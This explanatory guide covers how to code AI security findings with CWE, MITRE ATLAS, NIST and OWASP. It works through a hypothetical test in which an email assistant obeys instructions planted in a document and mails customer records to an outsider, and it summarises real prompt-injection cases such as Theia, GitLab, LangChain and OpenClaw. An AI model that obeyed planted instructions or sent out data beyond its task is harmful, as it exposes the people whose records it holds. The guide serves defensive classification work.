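This distinction mattered for a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a tool for writing software. An attacker could put prompt templates in a malicious repository (a project folder that programmers share), and Theia used them to replace the AI's own instructions when someone opened the folder. The record listed by CIRCL has both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source. CWE-1427 alone would not show that Theia accepted instructions from a folder when it had no need to.

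The code for the assistant's email access depends on what the company wanted the assistant to do:

- If the assistant never needs to email outsiders, CWE-250 fits, and the repair is to remove the permission.
- If it sometimes needs to, but nothing checks whether a particular message is permitted, CWE-862 fits better, and the repair is to add the check.

A third candidate for the missing approval step is CWE-356, which MITRE renamed "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action" in version 5.0. It may fit if the problem is that nobody had to confirm the email, rather than that the sender lacked permission.

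The tester can put both codes in one report, with CWE-1427 first because that weakness let the attacker in. This order should not determine which weakness to fix first, because an approval step is easier to build and test than a model that never confuses a document with an instruction.

### Codes in published records

GitLab's flaw, CVE-2024-3303, has the single code CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a public vulnerability database, reproduces the full record. The attacker needed an ordinary account, and another user had to do something for the attack to work. This suggests the attacker planted text that the model later read while working for someone else, much like the tester's document. If the model was using the victim's own access to the private issue, a missing permission check was probably not the cause and CWE-1427 is enough. Outsiders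 can't confirm this because both technical reports linked from the record require permission to read.

In October 2026 GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, another flaw with the same weakness code. According to the CIRCL record, it could let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run in other people's names. The older flaw exposed a private discussion, so flaws that share a weakness code can cause different kinds of damage.

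CVE-2023-32786, a vulnerability in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software, is an example of a chain. MITRE describes how an attacker could use prompt injection (CWE-1427) to make the service fetch data from any web address (CWE-918), and possibly to insert the fetched content into later tasks. Listing both weaknesses records how the attacker gained control of the address (CWE-1427) and which part an engineer can repair most reliably (CWE-918), by restricting the addresses the service may fetch.

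Amazon's coding tool Kiro Web had a flaw in which crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user could run commands in the user's development environment. The flaw occurred with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. In November 2026, Amazon assigned it CWE-78 for the commands and CWE-1427 for the prompt. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the flaw among 32 records with CWE-1427.

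Another of the 32 is almost certainly misclassified. On 3 December 2026, IBM published a flaw in its operating system IBM i that lets a user gain extra privileges because a program calls a library without specifying where to find it. The description does not mention a language model. CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in places an attacker can control, fits well and differs from the assigned code by one digit. Anyone counting prompt injection flaws by code alone would include this one.

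The discouraged CWE-1426 has also led to errors. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three records that use it, two of them from the messaging platform Mattermost. In one, a plugin for AI agents failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. That description has nothing to do with checking a model's output, and CWE-862 seems to fit better. In the other, the product did not restrict which domains the model could contact, which is close to CWE-918.

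### Why attacks and weaknesses are hard to separate

MITRE lists *prompt injection*, the name of an attack, as an alternative term for CWE-1427, but notes that the attack can also exploit other weaknesses. In a research note published with CWE 4.20, MITRE says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, even after many discussions in its AI working group. Much recent research has focused on attacks or on describing how AI systems work. MITRE says elsewhere that early research on a new technology typically neglects root causes, and that there may not yet be enough detailed real cases to reveal the patterns.

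The difference matters for repairs. The coding tool Windsurf added a file's name to the user's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the name. The parrot poem, the assistant's leak and the Windsurf flaw are all prompt injection. But the first program can reject badly formed codes, the assistant needs limits on email, and Windsurf may be able to keep file names out of the prompt.

AI researchers often attribute prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between *control*, the instructions a system should follow, and *data*, the material it should process. A language model receives both as one stream of text. MITRE argues in its research note that this distinction is not necessarily as deep as the AI community thinks. Most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, which may come from the design, the code, the configuration or what a model learned from data. On this view, an assistant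 that sends records to a stranger has a weakness, whichever of these caused it to.

This is a sensible way to maintain a list, because a tester can observe behaviour but usually can't see inside the model. A classification that depended on the model's internal workings would be nearly unusable for hosted products. The argument is less convincing as advice on repairs, because language models still lack the dependable separation of instructions from data that databases have. The word "neutralization" in the name of CWE-1427 suggests that a proper method exists. MITRE even rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective defence, although the same entry says that a model often can't distinguish malicious language in a prompt from the rest. That rating looks too optimistic for free text like the assistant's documents.

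### AI problems without a code of their own

None of the four AI-specific weaknesses covers *training-data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, or *model extraction*, in which an attacker asks a model enough questions to build a copy. CWE also has no AI-specific code for biased output such as the recruitment model's.

CWE lists mistakes, so the lack of an entry named after an attack is not necessarily a gap. If a developer trained the recruitment model on data from an unknown source without checking it, CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity, describes the mistake reasonably well. But the entry does not cover the damage inside the model, which may remain after the developer deletes the bad data.

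Model extraction is harder to match to a CWE entry. A product that lets one customer send millions of questions might have CWE-799, improper control of interaction frequency. But a patient attacker could stay below any reasonable limit, and then it is hard to identify what the developer did wrong, because the model was only answering questions.

MITRE advises that a high-level pillar or class might still apply to a weakness that is unique to AI. When no precise code fits, a broad code with a sentence of explanation is better than an incorrect one.

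### What changed in CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0 mainly changed how MITRE records information about weaknesses. Entries can now list their *dimensions*, the aspects of a mistake they focus on, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology. MITRE can also record the dimension on which two related entries differ. For CWE-77 and its child CWE-1427, it could record technology, since only the child is limited to language models.

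The new "Overlaps" relation is for the uncommon case in which entries partly cover the same weaknesses. CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 look like candidates because both seem to apply to jailbreaks, but MITRE reports no change to either entry's relationships between versions 4.20 and 5.0.

Version 5.0 also has phases for the life of an AI system. Older entries could list design or implementation as the phase in which a mistake arose, but neither fits well if it arose while a model was being trained. CWE-1427 now lists training as a phase in which the weakness can arise and prompting as a phase in which testers can detect it. CWE-1434 lists fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as a phase for one of its defences.

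MITRE added 16 weaknesses in this version, including CWE-1461, which covers differences between the simulated and finished versions of a hardware design. The AI-specific grouping still contains the same weaknesses, but the grouping of general weaknesses in AI products changed, so a checklist copied from version 4.20 may be out of date.

MITRE released version 4.21 alongside 5.0 for tools that can't read the new format, so both will be in use for a time. Version 4.21 reduces some of the new information to notes. Version 5.0 retired three codes, including CWE-613 for login sessions that last too long. A report should therefore give the version next to the code, as in "CWE-1427 (CWE 5.0)", so a later reader can look up the definition the tester used.

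## Naming the attack with MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

The assistant's two weakness codes identify what an engineer needs to repair, but not the steps of an attack. An attacker would get a document to the assistant, have the assistant obey it, and receive the customer records by email. A security team needs that sequence to repeat the test or watch for a real attempt, and MITRE ATLAS has codes for the steps. NIST has a smaller set of codes, which it sorts by the attacker's goal.

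### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. There are five kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | A goal the attacker has at some stage | AML.TA0010, Exfiltration (getting stolen data out) |
| Technique | A way to reach that goal | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of a technique | AML.T0051.001, Indirect |
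| Mitigation | A defence against one or more techniques | AML.M0024, AI Telemetry Logging |
| Case study | A real incident or an exercise, broken down into techniques | AML.CS0042, SesameOp |

"AML" stands for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The prefix distinguishes ATLAS codes from ATT&CK codes, which look similar. Reconnaissance, for example, is TA0043 in ATT&CK and AML.TA0002 in ATLAS.

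MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, contains 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to physical presence where a camera collects its data. Staging covers preparation, such as building a copy of the target model to practise on. Attackers can do some of this on their own computers, where the victim cannot notice it.

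The tactics are not a fixed sequence, and most attacks use only some of them. One technique can also serve several tactics. An attacker who plants text in a company's files may want to gain access, to keep it, or both.

Mitigations are suggestions, so an auditor would not yet count them as controls. Logging a model's inputs can help a company discover that somebody submitted a hostile prompt, but it would not have stopped the assistant's email. Logging becomes a control once the company does it and can show the logs.

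### Versions and counts

Published counts of ATLAS techniques differ, partly because the list has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) launched the website with 30 techniques, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, cites MITRE's change log and gives 84 for the version released in November 2025. An archived copy of MITRE's May 2026 data, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), gives 101.

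| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | – | – |

In August 2026 the training company EC-Council reported 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The jump from 101 to 170 techniques is probably a difference in counting. If EC-Council included sub-techniques, there were about 70 of them, which is plausible given the 56 in November. Other disagreements look like mistakes. For example, an unofficial reference page, also called *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the November totals for version 5.4.0, which came out in February 2026, although Vectra AI reports additions in that version.

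These differences matter when a company sells or buys "ATLAS coverage". A product that detects 85 techniques covers 84% of a list of 101 and 50% of a list of 170.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Version numbers now show the year and month. As with CWE, the version belongs next to the code, as in "AML.T0051.001 (ATLAS 2026.07)".

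### What the maturity levels mean

In September 2025, MITRE added a field for *maturity*, the level of evidence that attackers can use or have used a technique. MITRE defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
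- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

The tester's 12 leaks would support "demonstrated" if the assistant was set up much as it is in daily use, and so would 40 leaks out of 40. Maturity depends on who has used a technique and where, so even a technique that fails 99 times in 100 can be "realized". This makes maturity a poor guide to how often a technique works or how much damage it does.

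Sub-techniques can have a lower rating than their parent. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, lists prompt injection (AML.T0051) as "realized", but PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* lists the form in which the instruction arrives through outside material as only "demonstrated". A risk manager who looks up only AML.T0051 would conclude that criminals already plant instructions in documents, which the sub-technique's rating does not support.

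The website has had a maturity filter since spring 2026. It helps a small team decide what to work on first, but a team that looked only at "realized" techniques would miss the technique central to the assistant's failure.

### How attacks on agents entered ATLAS

Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns agents. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with Zenity, an AI agent security company. The additions built on the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue that Zenity had compiled from its own and other published research. Some cover finding out which tools an agent has, or changing what it remembers, either within one conversation or permanently. Others cover using an agent's tools to collect data and send it out.

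In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The old name suggested a fault in the plugin. In the assistant's case, the email tool worked correctly, but the wrong party decided what it sent.

Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026, which included these techniques:

| Code | Technique | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0096 | AI Service API | Using an AI provider's interface as part of an attack |
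| AML.T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Getting passwords or keys through an agent's tools |
| AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Leaving harmful content where an agent's tools will fetch it |
| AML.T0100 | AI Agent Clickbait | Luring an agent that browses the web into an unwanted action |
| AML.T0101 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Deleting data with the agent's own tools |

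The first of these came from the SesameOp case, in which malware received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants. The traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. The attack did not require any AI system to malfunction, so an ATLAS code in a report does not by itself mean that an AI system failed.

Zenity has a commercial reason to want a long list of attacks on agents. That doesn't make the entries wrong, but it makes the maturity level worth checking before spending money on a defence.

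### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. On 9 February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of security incidents involving it. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) summarises the investigation. The investigators matched the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS tactics and techniques and drew the steps as an attack flow, a diagram of how each step leads to the next. They then looked for *chokepoints*, the techniques that attackers rely on.

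One OpenClaw case in ATLAS is dated 3 February, six days before MITRE published the investigation. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a hidden instruction in a web page could start an attack that gave an outsider control of the agent. As in the assistant's failure, the agent read planted text. The assistant carried out only one instruction, but an attacker with a control channel can keep sending new ones, so the OpenClaw case also involves the Command and Control tactic.

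ATLAS classifies the HiddenLayer case as an exercise, although Sundar calls the material "incidents". Under the maturity definitions, an exercise can show that a technique is "demonstrated" but not that it is "realized".

Seven is a plausible count of the new techniques, but it is uncertain. It comes from the unofficial *MITRE ATLAS* page, which carries a warning that its 2026 counts come from a vendor, and Sundar's announcement gives no number. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and more than 20 new case studies, for the whole phase of work that ended with the April 2026 release. Sixteen organisations contributed to that phase, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

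The chokepoints are the more useful result. Suppose three attacks on the assistant begin differently, with a planted document, a web page and a calendar invitation, but all end with an email to an outsider. The company could try to screen three kinds of input, or it could put one approval step in front of the email tool. It can find this shared step by comparing several attack flows side by side, but not from a list of techniques for a single attack.

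However, the result depends on the attacks in the sample. Researchers tend to publish attacks that are new or striking, and a new product attracts many researchers at once. If most of them start with prompt injection because it is fashionable, it will look like a chokepoint whether or not criminals prefer it. A company should repeat the exercise with its own tools and permissions before it relies on the result.

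The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has also become less clear. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its additions include prompt injection and information theft through AI agents, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. Many security teams already tag alerts with ATT&CK codes and may prefer to use one list for everything. ATLAS is still the better source for attacks on models themselves, such as poisoning training data.

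### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report also known as AI 100-2, first divide AI systems into two types. *Predictive AI* classifies or forecasts, as a spam filter does, and *generative AI* produces text, images or other content. Within each type, they sort attacks by the attacker's objective:

| Code | Objective | Type of AI | Example of an attack |
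|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.01 | Make the system unavailable or useless | Both | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |
| NISTAML.02 | Make it produce wrong results | Both | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| NISTAML.03 | Extract private information | Both | Membership inference (NISTAML.033) |
| NISTAML.04 | Get it to do something its owner forbids | Generative only | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) |
| NISTAML.05 | Tamper with something it is built from | Both | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |

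*Evasion* means altering an input so that a model misreads it, like the road sign in the CWE example. *Membership inference* means working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The last row differs from the others because a supply chain attack is a route the attacker uses to reach some other goal.

The index contains 23 different attack codes, far fewer than ATLAS. It includes codes for training-data poisoning and model extraction, neither of which has an AI-specific code in CWE. However, it lists extraction only under predictive AI.

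A reader can't infer an attack's objective from its NIST code, so a report should give both. NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, looks like a subdivision of NISTAML.01, but the index also lists it under integrity and privacy. Model poisoning has three separate codes for three groups. In June 2025, NIST noted on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report that page x, where the index begins, contains an error. Anyone copying codes from page x should check the pending corrections first.

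Besides objective and type of attack, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, what the attacker can access, and what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge is easy to forget in a test. If the assistant's tester had read its hidden instructions and knew the exact name of its email tool, the planted text may have worked better than an outsider's would. The report should then describe the 30% leak rate as the rate for a well-informed attacker.

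NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for future standards and guides, and its use is voluntary. It leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Until NIST finalizes it, a report should cite the 2025 edition by year, because codes in a draft can change.

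The draft uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI". The new term seems broader than it sounds, since much of NIST's summary of the draft repeats the 2025 summary with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) describes a typical SI agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools, which is also how an email assistant is built.

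That document also defines an "SI control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The assistant's leak doesn't qualify, because the assistant was following instructions planted in the tester's document. If it had emailed the records without those instructions, there would have been no attack, and neither ATLAS nor the NIST taxonomy would be of much use.

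### Coding the assistant's failure

To map the finding to ATLAS, the tester writes down what the attacker has to accomplish at each step, finds a matching technique, and notes whether the test showed that step.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Evidence from the test | Weakness involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document enters the company's systems | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access | None, because the tester supplied the document directly | None |
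| The assistant obeys the planted instruction | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution | 12 of 40 trials | CWE-1427 |
| The assistant looks up customer records | AML.T0085.001, Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Collection | To be checked in the logs | None, if it needs the records for its work |
| The assistant emails the records to an outsider | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | 12 of 40 trials | CWE-250 or CWE-862 |

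The first row describes what a real attacker would probably do if the company accepts documents through a public web form. PromptRiskDB's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers text that someone plants for an AI system to take in later. The tester skipped this step, so the report should mark the code as assumed. Otherwise a reader might think the tester also got past any checks the company runs on incoming files.

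The second row is the best supported. MITRE's *Indirect* covers prompts that reach a model through a separate channel, such as a database or website, and that the user may not be able to see. The direct form, AML.T0051.000, would apply if the attacker typed the instruction to the assistant.

The third code fits if the assistant used one of its tools to fetch the records from a customer database, but not if an employee had already pasted them into the conversation.

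AML.T0099, the technique for leaving harmful content where an agent's tools will fetch it, does not apply here. The assistant received the document as its input, and the second code already covers what happened next. AML.T0099 would apply if the assistant had opened the document from a shared folder by itself. Adding every technique that sounds similar makes a finding look more serious without giving the reader new information.

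The finding has as many as four technique codes and two weakness codes because technique codes record each step the attacker takes, while weakness codes record only the company's mistakes. Some steps involve no mistake by the company, such as letting the assistant receive outside documents or look up customer records.

One mistake can also allow many attacks. If the assistant could post to a public website as well as send email, a second attack might end with a different technique, but the weakness would still be CWE-1427. The number of technique codes is therefore a poor estimate of how much repair work is needed.

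The steps help to show where a defence would be useful. The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. In the test, the document always reached the assistant, the assistant obeyed it 30% of the time, and it always sent the email once it had obeyed. If an approval step stopped nine out of ten such emails, the leak rate would fall to 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%, without any change to the model. A tester who recorded only the final leaks would not see that the assistant still obeyed the document 30% of the time.

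The NIST coding is shorter:

1. The assistant is generative AI.
2. The planted instruction was meant to extract customer records, so the objective is a privacy compromise, NISTAML.03.
3. The attack is indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015.
4. NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources, is a reasonable second code because the attack made use of the email tool.

The objective is what the attacker wanted, which can differ from what happened. If the same document had crashed the assistant without leaking any data, the objective would still be a privacy compromise.

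The jailbreak that produces an insulting poem fits NISTAML.018, under NISTAML.04, and the direct form of prompt injection in ATLAS. Neither list has a code for the recruitment model's bias unless somebody caused it on purpose.

### Choosing between the two

ATLAS is usually the better choice for a single finding. Its codes are specific enough for another team to reconstruct the outline of the attack, and its links to mitigations and case studies give that team a starting point. Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack a system before anyone does. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on ready-made scenarios for testing defences, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

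The NIST taxonomy is better for sorting many findings into a few groups. A manager with 60 findings can learn more from "35 privacy, 20 misuse, 5 availability" than from 60 sequences of techniques. The taxonomy is also a good source on the limits of common defences, which Vassilev and colleagues discuss alongside the attacks. ATLAS can change every month, but the NIST taxonomy changes slowly, which suits a policy or contract that people will still be reading in two years.

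The tester can easily include both ATLAS and NIST codes, since the NIST codes fit on one line. The attack part of the assistant's report might read: "The attack was indirect prompt injection through a document (AML.T0051.001), followed by exfiltration through the email tool (AML.T0086). Delivery through a public form (AML.T0093) was assumed, not tested. These IDs are from ATLAS 2026.07. The NIST AI 100-2 (2025) codes are NISTAML.015 for the attack and NISTAML.03 for its objective."

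## Placing the finding in the OWASP risk lists

The ATLAS codes describe how an attacker could extract customer records through the assistant. A manager deciding what to fix first is more likely to ask which known risk this is and how it compares with others. OWASP has two ranked lists that help with this, one for applications built on language models and one for agents, and the assistant's failure belongs in both.

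### The list for language-model applications

The current edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The document has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and contains attack scenarios and defences as well as the ranking.

| Code | Risk | What it covers | Rank in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend | 1 |
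| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a person or place that should not have it, such as a log | 2 |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | The model can do more than its task requires, so a bad output can cause damage | 6 |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from elsewhere is unsafe or is not what it appears to be | 3 |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the model or with data it learns from or looks up | 4 |
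| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Missing limits let someone run up costs, slow the service or copy the model | 10 |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output is credible enough for a person or program to act on it | 9 |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other text that the application gives the model out of users' sight | 7 |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Someone exploits flaws in the similarity search that chooses text for the model | 8 |
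| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser, database or other component without checking it | 5 |

LLM09 concerns a common way of finding relevant documents. The application turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. If two customers' documents are in the same store and the search ignores permissions, one customer's question can bring up the other's documents, even if nobody has planted an instruction.

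Some neighbouring entries are easy to confuse. If a model returns a script and a web page runs it, the risk is LLM10. If the model invents a refund policy and an employee applies it, the risk is LLM07.

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. LLM10 fell furthest, even though OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says output handling fell because the risks above it became more urgent.

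### The list for agents

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 (AI Era, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, according to Tenable (2025). The list's codes start with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do |
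| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone takes advantage of the agent's identity or access rights |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Something the agent depends on is unsafe |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to produce or run harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Someone plants harmful content in what the agent remembers or retrieves |
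| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without enough protection |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or malicious agent departs from its intended goals |

ASI09 is relevant to the approval step that could have stopped the assistant's email. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get people to approve unsafe actions. If the assistant described the email as a routine reply to a client, a busy employee might approve it without opening the attachment.

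The agentic list also introduced the principle of *least agency*. Aikido, a security company, summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP first drew an explicit boundary between its LLM and agentic lists in the 2026 LLM edition. The LLM list covers a model that is a *component* of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that is an *actor*, with tools, memory that persists between sessions and the ability to cause effects elsewhere.

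If the hypothetical assistant only summarised documents for an employee to read, it would be a component. Its email tool makes it an actor, even if it remembers nothing between sessions. The boundary is not strict, because Excessive Agency, which is third on the LLM list, is mostly about tools. OWASP recommends reading both lists, since many real incidents fall near the boundary.

### Coding the assistant's failure in both lists

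OWASP has coded incidents in both lists itself. Its round-up for early 2026 did so for eight of them, according to Claw Times (2026). The tester can do the same by matching each code to a fact in the finding:

| Code | Supporting fact |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | The assistant obeyed a planted instruction in 12 of 40 trials |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Customer records reached an outsider |
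| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The assistant could email anyone without approval |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The assistant pursued the attacker's goal instead of its assigned task |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The email tool worked normally but sent records to the wrong person |

ASI03 would also apply if the assistant used access that the employee it was working for did not have. The finding does not show whether this happened, so the tester should check the logs before adding ASI03.

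Excessive Agency has three causes, which Citadelo illustrates with an email-summarising tool that only needs to read messages. The tool has excessive *functionality* if it can also send messages, excessive *permissions* if it can send them as any user, and excessive *autonomy* if it can send them without anyone confirming. The hypothetical assistant has excessive autonomy, and also excessive functionality if its work never involves writing to outsiders. Naming the cause makes the code more useful, because removing a tool and adding an approval step are different fixes.

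LLM03 would apply even without an attack. With the same limit missing, the assistant could have misunderstood an employee and emailed the records to a stranger by mistake.

Five codes are too many for a summary. The summary can omit LLM02 because the report will record the leak separately as an effect. LLM01 should come first because it describes how the attack worked, and LLM03 second because it points to the most dependable fix. The entry might then read: "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications: LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency. OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026 edition): ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation."

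The jailbreak that produces an insulting poem fits LLM01, whose definition includes input from ordinary users. The recruitment model's bias has no good match. The misinformation entry covers output that is wrong or unsupported, and applying it to a biased score would stretch that definition.

These ranks don't measure how serious the assistant's failure is. Excessive Agency is third across all the applications OWASP considered, but it could be the biggest risk for a company whose agent can make payments and irrelevant for one whose chatbot has no tools. OWASP has a separate scoring system, AIVSS, for the severity of AI vulnerabilities.

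### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that assigned each record to a category, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail for this. Steve Wilson, who started the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to influence the result.

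The community vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry up or down when the two sources differed widely.

Judging by the published order, OWASP probably did not use these weights to average each risk's positions in the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have been outside the top ten on incidents alone, so its average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. The vote and the incidents agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place.

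OWASP more likely combined scores. Suppose prompt injection scored 100 out of 100 in the vote and 10 on incidents, while Sensitive Information Disclosure scored 80 and 60. The totals would be 77.5 and 75, so prompt injection would narrowly stay first. With these invented numbers, a vote score of 96 instead of 100 would have reversed the order. The margin in the vote can matter as much as the 75/25 split.

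The two sources also agreed on Excessive Agency. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says they agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Invicti describes the agreement similarly.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that limiting this agency could make the system less secure. He also expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps, and argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it anew each time. These points are reasonable for an agent that maintains software, but they have little force for the assistant, which does not need to email strangers to repair itself. An employee who checks an outgoing message is also approving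 only that message, not all the assistant's future behaviour.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

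This could well be part of the explanation. If an approval step had stopped the assistant's email, the company would have had nothing to report. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting what a manipulated agent can reach can mean an attack is logged instead of causing a breach.

But companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, and Sensitive Information Disclosure still ranks high on incidents. OWASP would have to show that defences work better against injection than against leaks in general. Wilson's own comments make that harder to believe. He told ReversingLabs that people now regard prompt injection as unavoidable, and that attackers' methods are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. His comments are compatible with stronger defences against injection if most of those defences limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

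Records of attempted attacks would provide a better test. Many attempts and few successes in companies' logs would support the defence effect. If the logs contained few attempts, the simpler explanation would be that criminals seldom use the method. The "demonstrated" rating for indirect prompt injection in PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS fits that explanation, though it would also fit poor reporting.

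Under-reporting is a strong rival explanation because the CVE rules and suppliers' policies exclude many cases, such as in-house assistants and most jailbreaks. Databases of harm also have gaps. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. MIT, which has a tool that classifies the database's reports with a language model, warns the tool's users that reporting is voluntary and that the reports vary in quality and detail.

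The classifiers may also have put injection incidents in other categories. A public record of the assistant's failure might show only that customer data reached an outsider, because the company did not know or say how. A classifier would then reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure. The same incident can belong to both categories because injection can cause disclosure, and the disclosure is usually easier to see.

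This error could have moved prompt injection out of the top ten. If each record had one category and prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower, it had at most 603 records (6,639 / 11). If the true number was 900 and the classifiers put 40% of those in other categories, 540 would remain, few enough that it could fall outside the top ten. The 1,075 records without enough detail could also have changed the result if many of them involved injection.

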